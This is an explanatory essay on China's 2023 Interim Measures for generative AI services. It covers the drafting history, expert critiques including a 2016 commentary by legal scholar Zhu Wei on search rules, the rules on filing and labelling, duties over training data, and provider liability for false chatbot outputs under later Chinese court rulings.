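# Zhu Wei's views on China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services

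## Zhu Wei and the rules he commented on

Zhu Wei (朱巍) is a Chinese scholar of internet and communication law who has written for the press on new rules for online services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's first rules specifically for services like ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final text in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The Measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content.

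### Zhu's public role

In June 2016 the provincial news site Zhejiang Online published a commentary that Zhu signed as deputy director of the Communication Law Research Center at the China University of Political Science and Law, in Beijing. The commentary doesn't establish whether he still held that post in 2023, when the rules on generative AI came out. The Chinese characters of his name also help identify him, because several different names are written "Zhu Wei" in Latin letters. An English-language article that quotes a Zhu Wei without giving his university could be quoting somebody else.

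A search found no dated statement by Zhu on generative AI, ChatGPT, the April draft or the Interim Measures. He may well have made some, since the search covered only a little of the mainland press, where such remarks would normally appear. The 2016 commentary is a long signed article about an earlier set of CAC rules for search engines, the Provisions on the Administration of Internet Information Search Services, which the regulator released on 25 June 2016. It still gives a fairly detailed picture of how Zhu reads a new CAC rule and which parts he thinks are important.

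Zhu praised these rules as a milestone for bringing search services under the rule of law. He singled out Article 4, which wrote industry self-regulation into a legal document on search for the first time. He took this as a sign that Chinese internet governance was moving from mainly external control towards mainly self-regulation by the industry. He thought a self-regulating industry should hold itself to a higher standard than the law, which he considered the lowest grade of morality.

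Most of the article is about what a search company must do. Under Article 8, a company that "discovers" search results which "clearly" contain illegal information must stop showing them, keep a record and report the matter. Zhu read "discovers" broadly, to include finding illegal content through the company's own technical monitoring, human reviewers and data analysis, as well as through reports from the public and notices from people whose rights are at stake. On that reading, the duty can begin before anyone has complained.

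Article 10 calls for search results that are objective, fair and authoritative. Zhu tied authoritativeness to particular subjects, including illness, food and medicines, government policy, court judgments and major public events. He wanted medical information checked carefully to avoid a repeat of the case of Wei Zexi, a student who died in 2016 after paying for a cancer treatment he had found through Baidu, China's largest search engine. Zhu argued that search, although partly a commercial business, is still fundamentally a public information service, and that skewed results damage the public's right to know.

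Article 12 makes search companies responsible "according to law" for harm to users, and Zhu explained what that meant under the Tort Liability Law, which the Civil Code replaced in 2021. He included indirect infringement and mental distress in that harm, as well as direct loss, and he listed remedies other than money, such as an apology or the removal of a link.

He was more guarded about paid search. The rules required companies to check the credentials of paying clients, limit the share of paid results on a page and label each one conspicuously, but did not classify paid results as advertising. Zhu attributed this omission to the rank of the document. He argued that a regulator's rule cannot reinterpret a statute, in this case the Advertising Law, so the question had to wait for separate rules on internet advertising. This was the closest he came to a reservation, and he blamed a gap in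 existing law rather than the CAC's drafting. His point about rank has some bearing on the Interim Measures, which are also an order issued by government agencies under existing statutes, but this is an inference from the form of the two documents, not a comment Zhu made about the Measures.

The article is good evidence of what Zhu was willing to endorse in public when a rule came out. It is weaker evidence of what he would have changed, since scholars do not usually list their objections in an admiring commentary on a new rule. It also does not establish his opinion of chatbots. A search engine mostly points to material other people have made, while a generative service composes its answer, so a lawyer could consistently favour different duties for each.

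### What a press quotation can show

Much of what Chinese legal scholars say about a new rule reaches the public as a sentence or two in a news report. One example is *Public views sought on new AI draft rules* (Cao, 2023), which ran in the state-run newspaper China Daily on 12 April 2023, the morning after the CAC published its draft. It quotes Zheng Ning, who headed the law department in a school of the Communication University of China. Zheng called the draft timely and "a necessary guide for the future of the field", and added that it "also needs to help promote industrial development".

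The quotation shows that Zheng welcomed the draft within a day of its release, but with a vague condition. The draft had 21 articles, and the quotation does not show which of them she thought would hold the industry back, or whether she thought any would. It also does not show what the reporter asked or what an editor cut. A remark about the April draft does not establish her view of the final text in July, especially since the agencies had substantially rewritten it in between.

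Signed articles give readers more to check against the draft and the final text. In an opinion piece in China Daily (2023), published the day before the comment period closed, an associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law considered the data that goes into a system separately from the content it produces. The writer argued that the draft would probably impose heavy costs on the industry and hoped the final version would reduce them. China Daily had therefore published both a brief welcome and a fairly critical essay on the draft within a month, which is a reason not to treat everything in a state-run outlet as a single official line.

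What people told reporters may differ from the comments they sent to the CAC. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used public statements by companies and legal experts to infer what they probably submitted. This is sensible when the submissions are unavailable, but each inference is still a guess. Even if a change in the final text exactly matched a scholar's published wish, that would not prove the scholar caused it, because others may have asked for the same thing.

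No record has emerged of Zhu taking part in the drafting. There is some evidence that Zhang Linghan, a professor at the same university, has had a role in Chinese AI regulation generally. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes Zhang as an active contributor to the country's consultations on AI rules and as the leader of a group of scholars who proposed a text for a Chinese AI law. The newsletter's writer claims to be a close friend of Zhang's, so the description may be slightly generous, but the proposal is a concrete piece of work. Zhang's involvement doesn't show whether Zhu had any.

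### From the draft to the final text

China already had rules on algorithms before the Interim Measures. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, Chinese regulators have addressed particular technologies as they appeared rather than through one comprehensive law. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or products a user sees, came into force in 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, followed on 10 January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023), a briefing on China's new AI rules by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

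The deep synthesis rules already covered much of what ChatGPT does. Toner, in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, called them the most important reference point for understanding the April draft and thought they had laid a solid first foundation for regulating systems that generate text. But the CAC issued the draft only three months later, which suggests it did not think the existing rules were enough for the new chatbots.

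The number of those chatbots was growing. Baidu had unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023, and in early April Alibaba invited business customers to test a model called Tongyi Qianwen, as Cao reported. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gave fraud as an example of the risks the rules were meant to control.

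The public could comment from 11 April to 10 May. According to the order that accompanies the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), an executive meeting of the agency approved the Measures on 23 May. Six other bodies consented: the police ministry, the broadcasting regulator, the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), and the ministries of education, of science and technology, and of industry and information technology.

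The order is dated 10 July. The agencies released it on 13 July, which gave companies a little under five weeks before it took effect.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that the agencies had substantially revised the draft in response to public feedback. The size of the changes suggests that the CAC had not made up its mind beforehand, although thirteen days is a short time to consider the responses to a national consultation. Some of the rewriting may also have happened after the May meeting, while the other six bodies were considering the text.

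Article 1 changed between the April draft and the final text. In DigiChina's English translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), Article 1 gives the purpose as the healthy development and standardised application of the technology, and it names three statutes as the legal basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The final Article 1 adds a fourth, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which suits a text meant to encourage research. It also adds national security, the public interest and the protection of lawful rights to the list of purposes, so the final text is not simply a softer version of the draft.

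### Who the Measures cover

The change with the plainest practical effect is in Article 2, on scope. The draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products" with generative AI, in DigiChina's translation, so a company could reasonably have feared that merely training a model in a laboratory would bring it under the rules. The Chinese sentence was less clear. Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the two versions, shows that in the old wording a phrase about providing services to the public in mainland China follows the words on developing and using products. That phrase can be read either as a condition on everything before it, so that development counted only when it led to a public service, or as a further activity on the list.

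Article 2 of the final text removes the doubt. It says the Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. A separate paragraph excludes companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies and other professional institutions that develop or apply the technology without offering such services to the mainland public.

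Under this paragraph, whether the Measures apply to an organisation depends on what it does with the technology, regardless of its legal form. A university that trains a language model for its own experiments is outside the Measures, but comes under them if it opens the model to the public as a chatbot. An insurance company whose staff draft internal memos with a generative tool is also outside them, while a firm that sells a chatbot to the general public is covered.

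In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), the Chinese version of their analysis, Duan and her colleagues wrote that excluding research greatly reduced the burden on developers still building a model, and that excluding internal use reassured the many businesses that wanted to connect to a generative service to work more efficiently. The lawyers saw both as signs of a cautious and tolerant approach to a technology that was not yet mature, in keeping with Article 3's principle of giving equal weight to development and security.

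Article 2 does not define "the public", so a service open only to selected business customers, like Alibaba's test in April 2023, is a harder case than a chatbot that anyone can download. There is an exception for news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation: if the state has made other rules for using generative AI services in these fields, those rules apply. The location of the audience matters more than the nationality of the company, since Article 2 refers to the public in mainland China and is not limited to Chinese firms.

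The exclusion is also narrower than developers may assume. It lifts only the obligations in the Interim Measures, such as the security assessments required of some public services and the duties over training data and outputs. The underlying statutes still apply, so a laboratory that trains a model on personal information and never releases it must still comply with the Personal Information Protection Law.

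## Development, security and the conditions for offering a service

A company offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must meet conditions on what the service may produce and on the steps required around its launch. No dated remark by Zhu on generative AI is available, so it is unclear whether he saw regulation as a condition of growth or a hindrance to it, or whether the softer final text changed his emphasis. Other Chinese specialists debated the draft in some detail, including Kang Tianxiong in a critical China Daily commentary of May 2023, *Draft aims to promote healthy development of AI*. Several of their objections correspond to changes in the final text.

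### Was the April draft too strict?

Kang accepted that providers should take on more obligations, because data and personal information need protection. The draft listed companies' duties and the penalties regulators could impose, but Kang wanted it to also address the limits of companies' responsibility and of regulators' powers.

Other critics thought the rules had come too soon. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, a mid-2023 round-up of Chinese expert opinion, reports that Wang Bin, a law scholar at Nankai University, thought the state should tolerate some bad side effects as inevitable in a young industry. Wang Bin also thought that rules imposed too early keep the industry from maturing. Wang Ran of Tianjin University doubted whether more rules were needed, since the draft closely resembled existing rules on deepfakes and algorithms.

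Critics also objected to particular clauses. Zan Lingxiao, who worked at a district prosecutor's office, thought the law should target people who use generated content to spread misinformation, instead of putting every burden on the provider. Zan also saw no reason to require identification from chatbot users when search engines don't require it. Zhuge Da, a prosecutor in the same office, objected to a clause against users becoming dependent on the technology, which many people already used as a professional tool. Wang Ran wanted to let providers profile their users, as most online services do. Tian Ye, also at Tianjin University, complained that "provider" could mean either the developer of a model or a firm that builds an app on top of it. Three of these five critics taught at universities in Tianjin, so they are a poor sample of Chinese legal opinion, although China Policy reports that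 many experts suggested changes.

The draft's requirement that generated content be "true and accurate" was a particular problem. Language models work by predicting which words are likely to come next, and they sometimes get facts wrong, so no provider could comply with a literal reading. S&T Daily's *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023) gave a more lenient interpretation from Xiao Youdan, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xiao emphasized the second half of the clause, which required providers to take measures against false information. Under this interpretation, a company that took reasonable precautions would comply even if its chatbot occasionally made a mistake. This reading is sensible, but the draft did not require officials to adopt it.

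Some specialists worried more about the technology than about the rules. Fang Binxing, an engineer nicknamed the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, was alarmed by "information cocoons", in which people see only material that suits their existing views. He thought generated content could manipulate users and that this threatened the state. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that the technology was advancing faster than the state's ability to manage it. He wanted companies and government agencies to set up ethics committees, and research on safety testing to take priority over making the systems more powerful. In the South China Morning Post, Jane Cai reported a Tsinghua University academic's list of the technological, economic, social and political risks to China.

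Wang Bin and Zeng disagree mostly about timing. Wang Bin's argument works if the early harms are small enough to repair later, while Zeng's works if regulators are always late, since waiting for the industry to mature would delay them further. Neither offered much evidence in the summaries that survive in English, and little was available in mid-2023. Fang worries instead that a chatbot can steer people with entirely true statements, which a duty of accuracy does not prevent. A ban on profiling users might help a little, but it was one of the clauses Wang Ran wanted to remove.

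### What the agencies changed

The final text has no ban on profiling and no identification clause, although the Cybersecurity Law still requires real names for many online services. The clause on dependence now protects only minors. Article 4 no longer requires content to be true and accurate. It requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable, which is close to Xiao's reading of the draft. In the official Chinese wording, Article 4 also now applies to "providing and using" generative services, which partly addresses Zan's complaint about users. The final text does less to address Tian's concern, because its definition of a provider still does not separate a model's developer from a firm that builds on the model.

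The April version offered state support for basic AI technologies and encouraged the use of secure and trusted software, according to JW Insights' *China plans new AI regulations and seeks public views*. Article 3 of the final version, which sets out the general approach, also requires regulators to give equal weight to development and security, combine promoting innovation with governing by law, and supervise in a way that is "inclusive and prudent" and varies with the category and grade of the service. Under graded supervision, an app that writes birthday poems could face lighter demands than one that gives medical advice.

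But Article 3 does not specify the grades. Article 16 leaves the responsible agencies to write the detailed rules or guidelines, and Cao (2023) reported in *Measures issued for managing generative AI services* that their methods of supervision should be compatible with innovation. Article 3 also does not tell officials what to do when development and security conflict over a particular product. In *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) find that tension throughout the Measures and expect it to make them hard to implement.

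The agencies did not relax the rules on political content. Both versions prohibit content that promotes subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, along with violence and pornography. The draft also prohibited "fake information" and anything that might disturb the economic and social order. The final Article 4 refers to "false and harmful" information, so a wrong date in a history answer should no longer be a violation in itself. It also drops the words about economic order, but adds damage to the national image to the list of prohibited content. The same article requires measures against discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, from algorithm design through to the running of the service.

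Most commentators nevertheless noticed the relaxation. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called the final text much more supportive than expected and noted that it came a day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, the Japanese legal scholar Kawashima Fujio described a sharp turn from a control-heavy draft to a text that took more account of innovation. Angela Zhang (2024) went further in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and that much of their importance lies in the information they convey and the coordination they make possible, both of which help the industry.

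Her argument is persuasive on consumer protection, where many of the duties ask only for "effective measures". It fits the content bans less well. *A Red Flag*, an article from Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, says the Communist Party is committed to retaining control over information and must reconcile this with a political need for growth through technology. The bans serve that commitment, and the agencies seem to have cut the burdens that did not affect it and kept most of the ones that did.

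Some saw no conflict between rules and growth. In *China issues temporary rules targeting AI-generated content* (2023), Zuo Xiaodong, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, told Global Times that the spread of AI through industry had revealed both great potential and security risks, and that this was why regulating its development had become a top priority. Xinhua, the official news agency, took a similar line in *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023), which listed the measures to boost the technology before the norms for providers.

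### Penalties

The April draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches that no existing statute covered. Regulators could impose them when a provider refused to correct a problem or the breach was serious, and could also suspend or end the service. The final Article 21 drops the fines and the power to end a service, as PwC China noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a briefing on the Measures. Where no statute applies, officials now begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the breach is serious.

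PwC China took this as a sign that the authorities preferred to guide companies towards compliance before punishing them. Dropping the fine mattered little, since 100,000 yuan is trivial for a company like Baidu. Giving up the power to end a service is a bigger concession, although a long suspension could hurt a chatbot with competitors nearly as much. Providers can also still be penalised under other statutes, for example with a much larger fine under the Personal Information Protection Law for mishandling personal information.

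### Getting a service to the public

The draft would have required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for every generative service offered to the public. Article 17 of the final text limits both to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from CAC rules of 2018, which apply it to services such as forums, chat rooms and short-video services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity. The provider of a tool that removes photo backgrounds could reasonably argue that it falls outside this definition, but the provider of a general chatbot would have a weak case.

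The 2018 rules let a company do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The assessment covers matters such as how the company verifies users, keeps logs and deals with illegal content, and the company then submits a report to the authorities. For the filing, the company gives the CAC its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment of that algorithm. It must update the filing if it changes the algorithm and cancel it if it closes the service. TMTPost (2023), a Chinese technology news site, listed the two procedures among providers' main duties the day after the Measures came out.

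A filing is formally a registration, and the algorithm rules allow a company to make it up to ten working days after the service starts, but for large chatbots it has worked more like a licence. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, when seven other companies and institutions, including ByteDance and SenseTime, also opened their models. Asian Legal Business described these as the first large models to pass registration under the Measures. Baidu may have needed some of those five months to improve the product, but eight launches within about two weeks of the Measures taking effect suggest that the companies were waiting for permission.

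Chinese scholars have since proposed putting licensing into statute through a model law, which has no legal effect. According to Legal 500, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the project, and the model law would have a dedicated regulator license high-risk AI activities.

A provider also needs to know what the authorities will accept as safe. In May 2024 the national committee for information security standards published a draft standard on this for comment. China Briefing's *China Releases New Draft Regulations on Generative AI* (2024) lists the security of training data and the protection of models among the draft's subjects. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that wants its service approved has good reason to follow it.

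An earlier technical document from the same committee, TC260-003 of February 2024, indicates what the tests involve. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making the chatbot decline anything remotely political. Together, the two refusal requirements let a company measure the equal weight that Article 3 gives to development and security, at least for one kind of failure.

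### Labels on generated content

On 14 March 2025 the CAC made labelling duties more detailed by releasing labelling measures and a compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September. They implement the labelling duties in the earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, as Inside Privacy explained in *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Generated content must carry a label that users can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for labels and preserve them, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

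Companies seem to have complied widely. In October 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026), on fake celebrity advertising, that the great majority of AI videos now carried labels. But it also found that people were using the labels to protect themselves. One account had cloned the face and voice of the actor Wu Yue in a video selling a skincare product, and the video carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content. The shop had sold more than 16,000 units of the product. The platform took the video down soon after Wu complained publicly, and later banned the account permanently.

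Viewers can learn from an AI label how someone made a video, but not whether the person shown agreed to appear or whether the claims about any product are true. Regulators therefore told platforms, in a campaign against fake personas in short videos that began on 30 September 2026, not to relax their checks just because a video has an AI label. Experts whom CCTV consulted suggested that platforms should also verify that the person had authorised the use of their face and had a genuine connection with the product on sale.

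## Responsibility for training data and for what a service generates

Zhu's views are also unknown on two questions, what makes training data lawful and who should be responsible when a chatbot produces something false, illegal or infringing. The second question includes whether a provider is a content producer, a platform or something in between, and how much responsibility the user should bear. Other Chinese lawyers have answered both questions since 2023, and courts have begun to decide cases on them.

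### Lawful training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied automatically from websites. Some of that text belongs to authors who never agreed to the copying, some describes living people, and some is wrong. Article 7 of the Interim Measures addresses each problem. Providers must not infringe intellectual property, must have consent or another statutory basis for using personal information, and must work to improve the quality of their data. They must also use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build on, so a company that uses one instead of training its own must still check where it came from.

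The April draft was stricter about copyright than the final text. It barred training data containing content that infringed intellectual property rights, so one pirated novel among billions of pages would have been a breach. The final text forbids providers to infringe those rights, so whether a particular use is legal depends on the Copyright Law. That law has no exception for AI training, and neither version of Article 7 settles whether a developer needs permission to train on a book it bought legally. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, described the legality of training data as a constraint on the industry, partly because a web crawler cannot identify the owner of the text it collects.

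Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, thought strict data rules would inevitably conflict with copyright law. According to China Policy, she proposed a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, and the use of compensation after the event to settle disputes. She also thought open licences and collective management, in which one body licenses the works of many authors, could help developers get permission on a large scale.

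Kang went further in his commentary, which also appears in China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023). He argued that developers only collect, read and train on data, so the law should not treat them as its creators, and he suggested limiting civil liability to commercial uses of copyright works. That limit would protect a university's free chatbot, but most of the companies that authors might want to sue are commercial.

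No company can realistically ask everyone named in a copy of the web for consent. Chen Zhi, a researcher on science policy, reported doubts in the same China Daily feature about whether officials could enforce the consent rule, because the source of data is so hard to trace. But the Personal Information Protection Law already let companies make reasonable use of lawfully public information without consent, unless the person refused or the use would seriously affect their interests.

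On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court applied much the same principle to AI in a set of 24 opinions, which guide lower courts. The Beijing News reported in its commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) that, under the opinions, using lawfully public personal information to train a model is generally not an infringement if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not clearly refused. The newspaper also asked how courts would measure a "reasonable scope", which will probably take several cases to answer.

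Under the opinions, courts should also protect a developer's interest in data it has lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed. People's Daily Online (2026) gave the example of a company that spent almost three years building a collection of speech recordings, then found part of it on another firm's website, where registered users could download it. A firm that trained a model on the download might therefore have a problem with the source of its data even if every speaker had agreed to be recorded.

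### From ensuring accuracy to improving it

The draft required providers to be able to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Several groups of experts asked the CAC to change or remove this clause. Zhang Ping thought it impractical to expect developers to verify accuracy. The requirements also conflict, because a diverse collection of text will contain novels, obsolete textbooks and opposing opinions, and removing everything false would make it much less diverse.

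The final Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and make them more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An official therefore has to judge whether the provider did enough to improve quality, whereas under the draft the official could have found a breach from a single false document. Cai Peng (2023), who compared the two versions for the law firm Zhong Lun, found the duties in the final text generally more restrained.

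TC260-003, the technical document that sets the refusal tests, also sets thresholds for training data. Providers should not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Before training, people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass. These checks cover prohibited material more than factual mistakes, so a dataset with many unintentional errors could pass.

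### Producer or platform

Article 9 makes a provider responsible, according to law, as a producer of online content. CAC rules in force since March 2020 already distinguished producers, who make, copy or publish content, from the platforms that carry it. A newspaper that publishes a false story is a producer, while a forum where a reader posts the same story is a platform and mainly has to manage what users post. Article 9 treats a chatbot company as a producer, like the newspaper. It also makes the company responsible for any personal information it handles and requires it to have an agreement with registered users setting out each side's rights and duties.

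The equivalent clause in the draft was Article 5. In the DigiChina translation (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), it made a provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. It expressly included companies that let others use a model through a programming interface, and the final text keeps them in its definition of a provider.

Tian Ye's complaint that "provider" was poorly defined matters for assigning responsibility. If a travel company puts another firm's model into its app, the travel company writes the model's instructions and can filter its answers, but only the developer can retrain it. Both appear to be providers, and Article 9 gives them the same responsibility for a false answer without dividing it between them. Tian wanted separate categories for technology providers and content providers, and for direct and secondary users, which would at least have given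 a regulator a starting point for dividing responsibility.

Kang described a provider as both a platform and a "content co-creator". If the service only copied and passed on existing material, he thought it should have the safe harbour of an ordinary internet platform and no duty to review content. If it composed something, alone or with a user, it was in his view producing content. Most chatbots would seldom qualify for the safe harbour under this test because they compose nearly all of their answers, even though Kang wanted to lighten providers' burden. He also complained that the draft neglected users, who help create the output.

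Courts have given users a larger role in copyright. At a conference in July 2026, Wang Yanjie, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, described a case about a picture that the plaintiff had made with AI software by writing prompts and revising the result many times. The court held that the plaintiff owned the rights in the picture and that the defendant had infringed them by using it without permission, according to *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”，司法如何追赶技术狂奔的速度？* (National Business Daily, 2026), a report on how courts are keeping up with AI. The same picture can therefore have the user as its author under copyright law, which determines who may profit from it, and the company as its producer under Article 9, which determines whom a regulator can hold to account.

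### A chatbot invents a crime

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a named accountant was convicted of embezzlement, though nobody has ever charged him with anything. The user, who is one of his clients, mentions the answer to him, and he complains to the company that runs the chatbot.

Read literally, the April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, so the company was in breach as soon as the answer appeared. The draft also made the company responsible for the answer as its producer. Once the company learned of the damage to the accountant's reputation, Article 13 required it to stop generating the claim and prevent the harm from continuing. The accountant could also ask the company to correct, delete or block his personal information. Article 15 required the company to filter the content and, within three months, train the model further to prevent it from generating the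 same thing again.

Under the final text, an official would ask instead whether the company had taken effective measures to make its answers accurate and to avoid harming people's reputations. The company is still a content producer under Article 9, and it must have a convenient complaints channel and publish its time limits for responding. The accountant can still ask for a correction or deletion.

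Article 14 governs what the company must do about the answer. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. It must also correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report the matter to the authorities. The Measures no longer include the three-month deadline. If the client had deliberately used the service to spread lies about the accountant, the company would also have to act against the client, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account, and keep a record.

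The company would probably start with a filter that blocks the accountant's name when it appears near words about crime. A filter is quick to add, but it may also block true information about someone else with the same name. Retraining is slower and less certain to work, because the model generates the claim from patterns in its training data rather than from a stored sentence that an engineer could delete. A differently worded question may bring the claim back.

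The words "illegal" and "discovers" in Article 14 are open to interpretation. The draft required action on any content that did not comply with the Measures, while the final text refers to "illegal" content. A false accusation of embezzlement is probably illegal, because the Civil Code protects reputation, but a wrong date of birth probably is not. A complaint clearly counts as discovery, but the article does not specify whether the company must also search for such errors itself. Zhu interpreted the same Chinese verb in the 2016 search rules to include a company's own monitoring. Under Article 14, that reading could require the company to act before the accountant had heard of the problem, though there is no record of Zhu applying it to a chatbot.

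Li Aijun, who directed an institute of internet finance law at Zhu's university, considered Article 14 favourable to companies. Writing in July 2023 in *财经三人谈*, a three-expert feature in the Chinese edition of Global Times, Li called it something like a safe harbour, since a provider that stayed within the limits would be acting lawfully. This reading is generous, because Article 14 sets out what a company must do about illegal content but does not exempt a company that complies from liability. Prompt action would still help the company show that it had been careful, and a regulator might well take no action against it. But the Measures are an order issued by seven agencies, which cannot remove the accountant's rights under the Civil Code.

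### Who pays for the harm

The Measures give the accountant no compensation, so he would have to sue under the Civil Code. Under the Code's "notice and necessary measures" rule for online platforms, the injured person sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence, and the platform must forward it to the user responsible and take necessary measures, such as deleting the material. If the platform fails to act in time, it shares liability for the additional harm. A platform that knew or should have known about the infringement can also be liable without a notice. Chinese scholars disagree about whether a chatbot company can rely on this rule when its own system generated the offending words.

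Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, thinks it cannot. In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on defamation by generative AI, Cheng argues that the output is the provider's own act. The provider is liable if it was at fault, and failing to meet a legal duty counts as negligence. If the provider has met its legal duties, a court should look at the circumstances, including what the technology could do at the time. Cheng says defamation also requires publication to a third party. In this example the chatbot made the accusation to the accountant's client, but if it had made it only to the accountant, he would have no defamation claim.

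A false report of a conviction is also false personal information. Zhu Xiaofeng, who is not the Zhu Wei of the 2016 commentary, proposes a different burden of proof for lawsuits over such information in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026). If the company infringed as a handler of personal information, the court would presume fault, and the company would have to prove that it had been careful. In other cases the injured person would have to prove fault. The presumption could greatly help an accountant who has no access to the company's records, but he would still face the problem of causation, which Zhu Xiaofeng describes as particularly hard to prove.

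Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, takes the opposite view from Cheng on notice, though he is writing about copyright. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong argues that generative AI platforms still count as network service providers and that courts should apply the notice rule to them by analogy. He blames part of the confusion on Chinese regulatory documents that do not clearly distinguish providing content from providing a service. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a copyright owner can often point to a particular protected work, while a false accusation may exist only in the chatbot's answer.

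The Guangzhou Internet Court, one of three Chinese courts that specialise in online disputes, issued an early copyright ruling in February 2024. A company's AI service had generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, for its users. The court found that the company had not taken reasonable care and had breached both the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis rules. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan and to take technical measures against further infringing images, as Xinmin Weekly reported.

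The company in that case had used another firm's model through an interface, a situation close to the one Tian had worried about. The court held the company responsible for its service's output and for preventing a repeat, but refused to order it to delete the Ultraman material from the training data because it had not trained the model. That was a sensible division, though the decision did not settle what responsibility the model's developer might have.

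In a more recent case before the same court, an institution sued after a user asked a chatbot whether the institution was "legitimate" and the chatbot said it was not. The court noted that the question allowed only a yes or a no, that "legitimate" had no clear meaning, and that the user's wording had steered the answer to some extent. It held that the provider could not bear all of the responsibility. According to National Business Daily, Hu Jianmin, an official of the court, said it had also examined whether the provider's data sources were credible, whether its technology met the prevailing standard and whether anyone had intervened in the output.

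The point about vagueness is fair, but the point about yes-or-no questions is weaker. People often ask chatbots such questions, and a provider can expect them. If the accountant's client had asked whether the accountant had a conviction for embezzlement, that yes-or-no question would have been clear, and it is hard to see why the client should share the blame for a false answer.

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026 adopt a version of the notice rule. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot foresee every prompt, and they produce too much output to be required to predict, review and intercept each answer. But once a rights holder notifies a provider of infringing content, the provider can and should take necessary measures, whether the cause was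 the model's own error or a user's malicious prompting. Li Jian, who heads one of the court's civil divisions, added that in copyright cases nobody escapes liability merely because an AI generated the content, and that responsibility should match a party's control and its duty of care.

The accountant therefore has a much stronger case if the company ignores his complaint and the chatbot repeats the accusation. The company did not have to check the first answer before the client saw it, although it might still be liable for that answer if it had been careless in some other way. Under the opinions, a court may also accept his account of what the company's records contain if the company holds them and refuses without good reason to produce them. If he can show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, he can ask for an order to stop the infringement before the case ends. A user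 who deliberately used a chatbot to defame him could face prosecution if the conduct amounted to a crime.

Courts still have to decide what counts as a "necessary measure" for a chatbot. Deleting a post is simple, but a model can repeat an accusation in thousands of wordings. Xiong's article proposes a test for copyright that might also work here. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces the infringing content, the necessary measures can include changing the model's relevant parameters. A false claim that appeared once and nobody could reproduce would presumably require less.
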